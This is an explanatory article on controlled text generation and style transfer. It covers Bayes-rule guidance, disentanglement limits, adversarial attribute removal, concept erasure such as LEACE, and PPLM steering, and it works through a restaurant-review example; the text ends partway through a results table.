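# Steering the meaning and style of generated text with labels, classifiers and guidance

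## What is controlled, and where in a language model?

Controlled text generation is a branch of natural language processing that tries to make a language model produce text with a chosen attribute, such as a sentiment, topic, tone or level of formality. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, searched the field's main archive and found 110 papers that proposed a new model or control method. Those papers most often controlled sentiment, topic and required keywords. Some methods retrain the model for each attribute, while others leave the model unchanged and alter how it generates text. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), retraining takes a lot of data and computation for every new attribute and can damage the model's general fluency.

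Suppose we want to turn this restaurant review into a positive review of the same meal: "We had the roast chicken and the lemon tart. The chicken was dry and the waiter forgot our drinks." A good result might read: "We had the roast chicken and the lemon tart. The chicken was tender and the waiter looked after us all evening." This keeps the dishes and the waiter but makes the opinion positive. The rewrite would fail if it praised sushi, which wasn't part of the meal, or if it wasn't fluent English, as in "chicken lovely best tender great".

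The example stretches the usual meaning of "style", because whether the chicken is dry or tender is a matter of fact. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) therefore uses the broader term "attribute", which also covers changes of meaning, such as a change of sentiment, that a linguist would not count as style. The content to preserve is then everything the requested change does not affect.

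Rewriting a review also differs from writing a new one. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) defines style transfer as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of a new text t′ given a desired attribute s and an original text t. Free generation has no t, so if s is positive sentiment, any positive review is acceptable.

### Four places where control can act

Most language models generate text from left to right in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given "The chicken was", the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability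 of a text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

These next-token probabilities are the easiest place to intervene, since making "tender" more likely and "dry" less likely requires no knowledge of the model's internals. *C3TG* (2025), for example, pairs a large language model with classifiers for attributes chosen from a set of 17, and shifts the token probabilities according to the classifiers' scores.

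The hidden states are further inside the model. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. One part of the layer (attention) mixes in information from other tokens, and another part transforms each token's numbers separately. The model computes the logits from the hidden states at the top of the stack, so changing the hidden states lower down can alter many later word choices at once, including words that nobody listed in advance.

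*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) changes the stored numbers that GPT-2 keeps from earlier tokens and uses to predict the next one. The版本 used had 345 million parameters. The method moves these numbers along the gradient of a sentiment classifier, the direction in which its score rises fastest. Starting from "The chicken", the model produced praise for a moist and perfectly cooked dish when steered toward positive sentiment, and a passage about "The chickenpox epidemic" and a bad flu season when steered toward negative. Both passages have the intended sentiment, but the method did not require the model to keep writing about food.

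A sentence autoencoder can be used to control a whole sentence at once. Its encoder compresses the sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, the latent vector, and its decoder reconstructs the sentence from that vector alone. To make the review positive, we could encode a sentence, move its vector toward the region where positive sentences lie, and decode the result. This works only if the points along the way decode to proper sentences, which an ordinary autoencoder does not ensure. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) reports that the path between two sentences in an ordinary autoencoder had sharp jumps and passed through ungrammatical sentences. A variational autoencoder smooths the space with a penalty that pulls the latent vectors toward a simple bell-shaped distribution. It is trained to keep this penalty low while also reconstructing sentences accurately (Zhang,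 2026, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*).

*Optimus* (2020), a variational autoencoder built from pretrained language models, illustrates what smooth means here. One path starts at "the little girl plays with the toys" and ends at "there are children watching a train". A tenth of the way along, the child plays with a toy train. At four tenths, "the children play in the playground", and at seven tenths they are watching a show. Each step is a sentence, but the number of children, the activity and the place change together, which is awkward for anyone who wants to change only one.

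Early sentence autoencoders also lost accuracy as sentences grew longer, but a recent one handles much longer texts. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) split a small pretrained language model at a middle layer, using the lower layers to encode and the upper ones to decode. Their better version reproduced 97.4 percent of news documents word for word in a test with texts of up to 1,024 tokens, or about 760 words. Its latent is much larger than the single vector of the classic design, with 256 vectors of 896 numbers each. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that any direction in the latent corresponds to sentiment.

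The remaining place to apply control is in a diffusion language model. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains how the common masked variety works. During training, a random share of the tokens in a text is hidden, and the model learns to fill them in. Generation starts with every token hidden. The model predicts all the missing tokens, the program keeps a few of the predictions, and the process repeats until every blank is filled. Halfway through, the review might consist of "We had the", "chicken", "tart" and "waiter" with blanks between them. This half-finished passage is the noisy state, and a method can use all of it to steer which words fill the blanks.

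A left-to-right model never changes a token after writing it. Plain masked diffusion also leaves each blank as it was first filled, but newer versions mask some tokens again or start from random words and keep revising them. Revision is useful for control because a later step can still replace an early "dry" with "tender". Open diffusion models, including LLaDA and Google's Gemma Diffusion, now have billions of parameters. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, nobody has yet scaled the approach to the size of the leading left-to-right models.

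### Labels, classifiers and Bayes' rule

We need outside information, usually labels, to tell which direction in any of these sets of numbers corresponds to "positive". A label is an annotation, by a person or a model, that a text has an attribute, such as that a review is positive. A classifier trained on many labeled texts can then estimate p(a | x), the probability that a new text x has attribute a.

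The classifier can be very small. Dathathri and colleagues averaged the language model's internal numbers over the tokens of a sentence and trained a single layer on the averages, with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute. The layer multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results. The labels came from film reviews, but the classifier could still steer text that began with "The potato" or "The country". *Taming the Beast* (2021) applied the same design to a conversational model, and again the labelled sentences did not have to be conversational replies. For some attributes, labels are unnecessary because a list of banned words is enough to recognise the crudest profanity, and a list of topical words can replace a topic classifier.

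Developers can skip the classifier and train a language model directly on labelled text, so that it learns p(x | a), the probability of a text given the attribute. CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters and more than 50 control codes, worked this way. The drawback is that its developers had to choose the codes before training. Most methods that leave the language model unchanged rely instead on a short piece of probability theory.

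There are two ways to write the probability that a text x occurs and has attribute a:

p(x, a) = p(x) · p(a | x) = p(a) · p(x | a)

Dividing by p(a) gives Bayes' rule:

p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x) / p(a)

The term p(a) is the overall share of texts with the attribute. It is the same for every candidate text, so it makes no difference to how the candidates compare, and one can drop it:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

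The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The first factor is an ordinary language model and the second is a classifier, and they can be combined without retraining either. *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (2022) applies the rule at each step of generation. The candidates are single tokens, and the classifier scores the unfinished text with each candidate added. That score should be the probability that the finished review will be positive, which is harder to estimate when less of the review has been written.

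A calculation with invented numbers shows the rule at work on "The chicken was". For simplicity the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Next token | Logit | Language model | Classifier (positive) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 2 | 66.4% | 5% | 11.1% |
| tender | 1 | 24.4% | 90% | 73.4% |
| served | 0 | 9.0% | 50% | 15.0% |
| happiness | −4 | 0.2% | 99% | 0.5% |

The last column is the product of the two percentages before it in each row, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100. "Tender" overtakes "dry" because the classifier gives it a much higher score. "Happiness" has the highest classifier score but almost no chance of being chosen, because the language model gives it hardly any probability after "The chicken was". The factor p(a | x) raises the probability of text with the attribute, and the factor p(x) keeps the text fluent. A method that uses only the classifier can produce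 strange text that scores well but that no one would write.

Many methods have an adjustable guidance strength, which sets how strongly the attribute affects the text. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) implements this by raising the classifier's factor to a power ω. Setting ω to 0 gives the original language model, and setting it to 1 gives Bayes' rule. Values above 1 exaggerate the attribute beyond what Bayes' rule gives. At ω = 2, the share of "tender" in the example rises to 88.5 percent and that of "dry" falls below one percent.

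The same rule applies to the other places of intervention if x stands for a latent vector or the next noisy state of a diffusion model. Classifier-free guidance also uses this rule, but gets the classifier's factor by comparing one model's predictions with and without the condition.

Nothing in the formula protects the meal. A glowing review of a sushi bar satisfies both factors perfectly well. For rewriting, the original text t has to appear throughout:

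p(t′ | s, t) ∝ p(t′ | t) · p(s | t′, t)

For rewriting, the first factor must come from a model that, given the original text, assigns high probability to faithful rewrites of it. An ordinary language model does not do this on its own, which partly explains why rewriting needs extra components.

### Attribute success, content and fluency

Researchers judge a rewritten text by whether it has the requested attribute, keeps the rest of the original content, and reads as natural language. Freely generated text has no original to compare it with. For this kind of text, Lorandi and Belz measured diversity as well as control and fluency.

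Researchers usually check whether generated text has the intended attribute with another classifier, which is easy to run but can mislead. Dathathri and colleagues compared their method with a version of GPT-2 that earlier researchers had trained to write positively. An automatic classifier found the intended sentiment in 77.8 percent of that model's samples, while human annotators, comparing samples side by side, found it in 13.3 percent. Results also depend on which classifier is used, so Lorandi and Belz averaged the scores of three when they retested 12 systems under the same conditions. Most results were worse than the original papers had reported.

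Content is harder to measure. The standard approach is to compute the similarity between the original and the rewrite, either by counting shared word sequences (as the BLEU score does) or by comparing vectors that represent the two sentences. Such a score drops when "dry" becomes "tender", even though that was the requested change, and an unchanged copy gets the highest score. Pauli and colleagues built 500 test samples to expose this problem. In one, the original headline has the president of China lunching with the Brazilian president. A loose rewrite in which the two strengthen their ties over lunch keeps the content, but a rewrite closer in wording loses it by replacing the Brazilian president with the first lady. Many similarity scores showed no correlation with human judgement on these samples. Pauli and colleagues argue that a sound measure has to account for the requested change.

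The common measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds of measure with human ratings and found that perplexity under GPT-2 agreed with the ratings only to a limited extent. For English sentiment rewriting, the correlation with human ratings of attribute success (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.51 for a trained classifier and 0.92 for GPT-4 prompted as a judge. For content preservation, the correlation was 0.24 for BLEU, 0.54 for vector similarity and 0.42 for GPT-4. Claims that a method preserves content therefore deserve more suspicion than claims that it changes sentiment.

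The criteria can also conflict. In one set of sentiment rewrites that Pauli and colleagues examined, the human ratings for attribute and content had a correlation of −0.34, so rewrites that changed the sentiment more tended to keep less of the content. On several other tasks, such as simplification, the two ratings rose together.

### What interpretable control would require

A method could do well on all three criteria without its user knowing what the control is. For control to be interpretable, a person must also be able to state what it means, such as "this sets how favourable the verdict is". The effect must follow from that meaning, so that increasing the control makes the verdict on the chicken more favourable. Other properties, including the dishes and the reviewer's level of formality, must stay the same.

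The last condition is close to disentanglement, a representation in which one attribute can change while the others do not. Zhang explains that this is difficult in transformers because the features of a sentence overlap as patterns spread over many numbers. Replacing "animal" with "bird" in a sentence about oxygen may therefore disturb unrelated parts of the meaning. Labels can make this harder. If the happy customers in a collection of reviews also write more casually, a classifier trained on those reviews may learn to detect the casual tone along with the praise, and a control built from it will change both.

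## Can labels separate a text's style from its content?

To change a review's verdict on the chicken and nothing else, a developer could use a sentence autoencoder whose latent vector has two parts, one for the sentiment and one for the rest of the review. Collecting labels takes time and money, but training on unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee that the two parts will separate this way, however much data there is. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

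### Why unlabelled text is not enough

Suppose that two numbers lie behind every review: z₁ for how favourable it is and z₂ for how formal. Suppose also that the two are independent and that each follows the standard bell curve around zero. Their joint density is then

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

The density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre. Plotted on paper, the reviews form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

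u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A decoder that receives them can rotate them back before writing, so it produces exactly the same reviews with the same probabilities. But the two pairs behave differently as controls. Take a favourable, casual review with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which corresponds to u₁ = 0 and u₂ = −1.41. Raising u₁ to 1 moves the sentiment from 1 to 1.71 and the formality from −1 to −0.29, so the review becomes both more favourable and more formal. Nothing in the collection of reviews shows that z₁ would have been the better control.

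The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors. There are always infinitely many one-to-one functions f that leave the distribution of the latent vectors unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. This holds even when the cloud isn't round. For example, if the points fill a square evenly, one can stretch each coordinate so that it follows a bell curve, rotate the points, and undo the stretching. It is impossible to determine from the texts alone whether z or f(z) produced them, so any representation a method learns from them is entangled with at least one of the two.

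The solution is to assume something about the data or the model, which machine learning researchers call an inductive bias. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, had already used the example of the rotated Gaussian, and they found conditions under which the problem goes away. If the content vectors form several clusters of different shapes, and a style can only stretch, rotate or shift all the clusters together, then one can learn from the texts how one style maps to another. Real styles may change sentences in more complicated ways.

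Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the assumptions built into existing methods were good enough in practice, by training more than 12,000 autoencoders with six methods on seven sets of pictures. A follow-up paper, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), reported that the choice of training objective explained only 37 percent of the variation between models. Settings and random starting points mattered more. Reusing settings that had worked well on another data set beat a random choice only 59.3 percent of the time. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. The theorem applies to text too, but the percentages may not, because the pictures were of simple shapes and cars.

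A sentiment label lets us choose among the rotations in the example by picking the one whose first coordinate best predicts the label. This identifies only the labelled attribute. If the latent vector also encodes formality, topic and many other properties, we can still rotate their coordinates among themselves.

### Training one vector to hold the style

Some styles can be separated from content at the level of words. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* describes systems that delete expressions typical of one style, such as "kindly" in a formal letter, and insert expressions typical of another. Many styles are too nuanced to capture in a list of words, so researchers turned to the latent vector.

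*Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) adds a short code c to the usual latent vector z of a variational autoencoder. The code represents the attributes to control, with one dimension for sentiment, and z represents everything else. A classifier predicts the sentiment of each generated sentence, and training adjusts the generator until the prediction matches c. The encoder must also recover the original z from the generated sentence. If switching c to positive also changed "chicken" to "sushi", the recovered z would change, and training would penalise the generator. A few hundred labelled sentences were enough, and the labels for sentiment and verb tense could come from different datasets.

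Hu and colleagues' classifier helps the generator, but Shen and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the classifier is an opponent. They had one collection of positive reviews and one of negative reviews, with no matching pairs. The encoder turns each sentence into a content vector, and the opponent learns to tell which collection the vector came from. Training adjusts the encoder to make this impossible, because a vector that can't be traced to either collection should contain no sentiment. In a refined version, the opponent compares rewritten sentences with real ones of the target style. Human judges found that this version changed the sentiment and kept the content in 41.5 percent of sentences, compared with 41.0 percent for Hu and colleagues' model.

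John, Bahuleyan and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, combined a helpful classifier with an opposing one and applied the pair to the content as well as the style. Their training works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a sentence into a style vector of 8 numbers and a content vector of 128 numbers. The decoder must reconstruct the sentence from both.
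2. A classifier predicts the sentiment label from the style vector. Training adjusts the encoder together with this classifier, which pushes sentiment into the style vector.
3. An adversary learns to predict the sentiment label from the content vector. The encoder stays fixed during this step.
4. The adversary then stays fixed while training adjusts the encoder to make the adversary's prediction as uncertain as possible.
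5. Another classifier must read the sentence's content from the content vector, and another adversary must fail to read it from the style vector.

The measure of uncertainty in step 4 is the entropy of the adversary's prediction. If the adversary gives the positive label a probability of p, the entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is highest at p = ½, when the adversary has no idea which label is right. The encoder and decoder minimise a weighted sum of all the goals:

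J = J_rec + 10 J_style − H_style + 3 J_content − 0.03 H_content

J_rec is the reconstruction error. J_style and J_content are the errors of the two helpful classifiers, and the two H terms are the adversaries' entropies, which are subtracted because training should raise them. John and colleagues needed a definition of "content" that a program could compute, so they used the set of words in the sentence, excluding common function words and words from a sentiment dictionary.

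To rewrite a sentence, the model kept its content vector and replaced its style vector with the average style vector of all training sentences with the opposite sentiment. In one example, this changed a description of waitresses from friendly and helpful to rude and lazy. According to a separate classifier, the swap produced the intended sentiment in 10.6 percent of Yelp sentences without the extra classifiers and adversaries, and in 93.4 percent with all of them.

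John and colleagues then trained new classifiers to predict sentiment from each vector. They did this for a plain and a variational autoencoder, using Yelp restaurant and business reviews and Amazon product reviews. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies and the majority guess, which is the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

| Sentiment read from | Yelp, plain | Yelp, variational | Amazon, plain | Amazon, variational |
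|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority guess) | 60.2% | 60.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Content vector | 65.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Style vector | 97.4% | 97.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Both vectors | 97.4% | 97.4% | 81.9% | 81.0% |

The style vector clearly holds the sentiment, and adding the content vector doesn't improve the prediction. John and colleagues conclude that the content vector contains no style information because it predicts sentiment only slightly better than the majority guess. On Yelp the margin is 5.6 to 9.5 percentage points, which is slight but shows that some style information remains. The separation is worse on Amazon, where the content vector beats the majority guess by 16 to 18 points, more than half the style vector's margin of 30 to 31.

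### What a fresh classifier can still read

When an adversary fails during training, the encoder may only have learned to evade that particular adversary. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, tested this on Yelp reviews. They trained an autoencoder whose decoder receives the sentiment label separately, alongside an adversary trained to predict the sentiment from the latent representation. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, to make the same prediction. They repeated the test with several different weights on the adversary's term in the training loss.

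| Adversarial strength | Adversary's accuracy during training | Fresh classifier's accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.03 | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |
| Classifier reading the sentences themselves | – | 97.7% |

At a strength of 10, the fresh classifier still read the sentiment correctly 85.2 percent of the time, even though the middle column alone suggests that nearly all of it had been removed. At a strength of 0.1, the fresh classifier did slightly better than with no adversarial training. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a classifier's success proves the attribute is still there, while a failure may only mean that the classifier is weak or badly trained.

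The leak is much larger than the one John and colleagues measured. The two models differ in architecture and training goals, so we can't tell from these figures which difference explains the larger leak.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found the same failure when they tried to hide the race, gender or age of a tweet's author. Their encoder learned a main task, such as predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, while an adversary was trained to predict the hidden attribute from the encoder's vector. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and choice of words. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right half the time. In the experiment on emoji sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 percent after 50 rounds of training. A new classifier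 with the same architecture reached 56.0 percent on the same tweets, and 59.7 percent on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

| Main task | Hidden attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
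| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information, and a good deal of it for race. Elazar and Goldberg tried to remove the rest with larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries brought the figure for emoji sentiment and race down to 54.8 percent, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. No setting worked best for every combination of task and attribute, and none stopped the leak completely.

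Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the adversary failed to remove some of the information about the attributes because rare words came up too seldom in training. Tweets contained rarer words when the classifiers consistently identified the author's race than when the classifiers disagreed. Overfitting seems less likely to be the cause, because newly trained classifiers could predict the attributes even from tweets the encoder had trained on. If rare words are the cause, the attributes would be particularly hard to remove from text, because every large collection of text contains many rare words.

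In another experiment, Elazar and Goldberg made one racial group more common among the writers of positive tweets and the other more common among the writers of negative ones, and trained the encoder without an adversary. The share of writers whose race a newly trained classifier could identify rose from 64.5 to 73.5 percent. They tested that classifier on balanced data, so it couldn't succeed by inferring race from sentiment alone. When two attributes go together in the labelled examples, as with happy customers who write casually, an encoder trained to detect one also stores more about the other.

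### Changing the style without separating it

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that rewriting doesn't need separated vectors, and they dropped the adversary. They instead adapted back-translation, a machine translation method in which a system translates a sentence into another language and learns to recover the original from the result.

Suppose the training data include "The chicken was dry" with a negative label. The model first rewrites the sentence with a randomly chosen label, say positive, and might produce "The chicken was tender". It then receives this output with the original negative label and is trained to recover "The chicken was dry". The original sentence serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to write pairs of matching reviews.

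A second exercise keeps the output fluent. The program drops and shuffles some words of a sentence, and the model must restore the original with the help of its label. If x is the original, y its labels, x′ the damaged copy and x̃ the model's own rewrite under random labels, training minimises

L = −λ₁ log p(x | x′, y) − λ₂ log p(x | x̃, y)

summed over the training texts. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between keeping the content and changing the attributes. Early in training, the rewrite x̃ has lost most of the original's content, which leaves the label as the only useful clue and teaches the decoder to rely on it.

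Each label, such as "positive" or "Mexican restaurant", has its own attribute embedding, a learned list of numbers. The model averages the embeddings of the requested labels and gives the result to the decoder in place of its first token. The encoder's output may still contain the old sentiment, which the decoder learns to overwrite. The model also merges the encoder's vectors in groups of five, keeping the largest value in each position, to stop the decoder from copying the input word for word.

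When Subramanian and colleagues added an adversary to this system, the results got slightly worse. On full-length Yelp reviews, the share of outputs with the intended attribute fell from 87 to 86 percent, and word overlap with the original (BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100) fell from 54.5 to 45.5. Removing back-translation lowered the overlap more, to 32.8. The label is still a control with a plain meaning for the user, but no part of the latent representation can be identified as the sentiment, so inspecting the model wouldn't explain what the control will change.

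### Erasing an attribute from a finished model

These early experiments used small recurrent networks trained from scratch on reviews or tweets. Such networks read a text one word at a time. Language models today are large pretrained transformers, so much of the later research starts from one of these models and tries to remove an attribute from its hidden states, an approach called concept erasure.

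Early methods identified a direction in the hidden states that predicts the attribute and subtracted it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes an extension of this idea called Iterative Nullspace Projection, which trains a linear classifier, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what remains. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as Dathathri and colleagues' small sentiment classifier does.

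*LEACE* (2023) shows that the repetition is unnecessary. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. For sentiment, this means the average hidden state of the positive reviews must equal that of the negative ones.

One direction of the proof is short. Let x be a hidden state, z its label, and b + Wx the output of a linear classifier. The error L has to be convex, which means that the error at an average of several outputs is never greater than the average of their errors. This is true of the usual training errors. It follows that

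E[L(b + Wx, z)] ≥ E[L(b + Wμ_z, z)]

where E is the average over all texts and μ_z is the average hidden state of the texts with label z. If all the μ_z are equal, the right-hand side is the error of a classifier that gives every text the same output. So no choice of weights can beat the best constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier that puts a little weight on the difference between them already does better than guessing.

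The eraser has to make the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. The solution is a single formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the hidden states, and W is now the matrix that rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the labels. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), erasing an attribute with two values removes at most one direction. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, an early transformer, the formula removed 17 directions. Iterative Nullspace Projection removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

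*LEACE* tests the formula on short biographies whose BERT vectors can be used to predict the person's gender. After erasure, linear classifiers could only guess the gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The profession classifier also became fairer, with the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession shrinking from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained that classifier on the erased vectors, the gap grew back to 0.158. This is probably because the formula equalises the averages for men and women across all biographies, and those averages may still differ among nurses or among surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this overall guarantee from a stricter one that must hold within each category of the task.

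Erasure can also show whether a model uses an attribute. Removing the information about parts of speech that a linear classifier could read from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model relied heavily on the erased information. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which *LEACE* attributes to damage to other useful information. Using only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

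The guarantee has limits even for a single number. Suppose the number is 1 for three quarters of the positive reviews, −3 for the rest, and 0 for every negative review. Both averages are zero, so the formula has nothing to remove, and a linear classifier trained in the usual way does no better than guessing. But a nonlinear classifier or a decoder can learn the rule "positive unless the number is 0", which is always right. Even the raw number is higher for a random positive review than for a random negative one three times out of four. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative when measured by ranking, even if the averages are equal.

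How much this matters depends on how language models store attributes. *LEACE* cites evidence that networks encode many features along straight directions, in which case linear erasure might be enough in practice. But *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes, which are small classifiers trained to read an attribute from hidden states, can readily recover a sensitive attribute after linear erasure. In the restaurant review example, a content vector could therefore pass every linear test and still carry the original complaint to the decoder.

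Recent methods try to close this gap. *Obliviator* directly targets nonlinear statistical dependence between the attribute and the hidden states. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the whole distributions of the classes instead of only their averages, and projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions. The fewer dimensions it kept, the harder the attribute was to recover, and in some settings probe accuracy dropped to nearly random. But the discarded dimensions can also hold content. SPLINCE, a method examined in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, protects part of the content by preserving the linear relationship between the vectors and a chosen task label. This requires labels for the content to keep as well as for the attribute to remove.

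*LEACE* conjectures that no general method can stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting an attribute without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the hidden states could contain the attribute in a form like encrypted text, which no practical classifier could find and no eraser could reliably remove. The paper also suggests building erasure into pretraining, but leaves open whether the model would then learn to store the attribute nonlinearly.

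*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* offers a guarantee for a nonlinear eraser based on an autoencoder. The guarantee depends on conditions that the full population of texts must meet, and a developer has only a sample of those texts. Its best-known test case is again gender in BERT's representations of people with different professions. The strong erasure there is encouraging, but BERT dates from 2018 and is far smaller than current language models, and a binary gender label is much simpler than tone or formality.

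## How does a classifier steer generation?

Methods that try to remove sentiment from the content part of a representation usually leave some behind. Classifier guidance avoids this problem because it does not try to remove sentiment. During generation, it repeatedly moves the numbers that represent the text in the direction that raises a classifier's score for the desired attribute. That direction determines whether the rest of the text stays the same.

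### One step along two gradients

Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule for a latent vector z and an attribute a into a sum:

log p(z | a) = log p(z) + log p(a | z) − log p(a)

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast the quantity rises as each number in z increases. The last term does not depend on z, so its gradient is zero:

∇ log p(z | a) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(a | z)

The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) derives the same sum for diffusion models and credits the method to Dhariwal and Nichol, who used it in 2021 to steer image generation toward a class label.

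Suppose that two numbers describe a restaurant review. The first, z₁, is how favourable the review is. The second, z₂, is how much of it concerns the food rather than the service, which we count as content. Both follow the standard bell curve, so the gradient of log p(z) is simply −z and points back toward the average review. The classifier is a logistic regression with weights w:

p(a | z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·z)), with gradient ∇ log p(a | z) = (1 − p(a | z)) · w

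The table follows one step of size 0.5 from the unfavourable review z = (−1, 0.5), for two different classifiers.

| | Weights (2, 0) | Weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" before the step | 0.119 | 0.182 |
| Gradient of log p(z) | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Gradient of log p(a \| z) | (1.762, 0) | (1.635, 0.818) |
| Sum of the gradients | (2.762, −0.5) | (2.635, 0.318) |
| New latent vector | (0.381, 0.25) | (0.318, 0.659) |
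| Probability of "positive" after the step | 0.682 | 0.785 |

The classifier with weights (2, 0) responds only to sentiment, but steering with it still changes the meal. The prior p(z) pulls the review toward the average, so the content coordinate z₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

A classifier could learn the weights (2, 1) if the reviews about food in its training data were mostly favourable. It raises z₂ to 0.659, so the new review says more about the food. This review is less favourable than the one steered by the other classifier (0.318 against 0.381), but its classifier gives it a higher probability of being positive (0.785 against 0.682) because it treats the additional discussion of food as evidence of a positive review.

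The prior also limits how far the vector moves. With weights (2, 0), repeated steps settle at about (0.52, 0), where the two gradients cancel and the probability is 0.74. If we drop the prior, z₁ grows without limit. At z₁ = 3 the classifier gives a probability of 0.998, but only about one review in 740 has a z₁ that large, so a decoder would have trained on few such vectors.

Every starting point leads to the same final vector, so this process alone would be a poor text generator. Practical methods therefore draw each token at random or add fresh noise at each step. Even so, *Generative Models* notes that classifier guidance noticeably reduces sample diversity.

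### Changing the hidden states before each token

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) of Dathathri and colleagues applies this idea to the numbers that GPT-2 stores from earlier tokens. There are two lists of them per token at each layer, called keys and values. Before each new token, the method does the following:

1. GPT-2 computes the probabilities of the next token, and the attribute classifier computes log p(a | x) from GPT-2's output.
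2. The program works backwards through the network to find the gradient of log p(a | x) with respect to the stored keys and values, and moves them a small distance along it. It repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. GPT-2 computes new probabilities from the altered keys and values, and the program draws a token from them.

If H stands for the stored numbers and ΔH for the change to them, each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

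Here α is the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and γ controls how much the program reduces differences in gradient length. When a word list replaces the topic classifier, log p(a | x) is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues warn that these updates alone soon produce unrealistic text that the classifier still scores highly. They added two safeguards, which serve as the prior in the example. One is a penalty that grows as the altered token probabilities move away from GPT-2's original ones. The other raises the altered probabilities to a power between 0.8 and 0.95, raises the original ones to one minus that power, and multiplies the results. A token with a near-zero probability under the original GPT-2 therefore stays unlikely.

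To find out how much the gradients contributed, the researchers compared gradient-based steering with a simpler method, which generates several samples and keeps the one with the best classifier score. Annotators judged whether each sample had the intended attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

| | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
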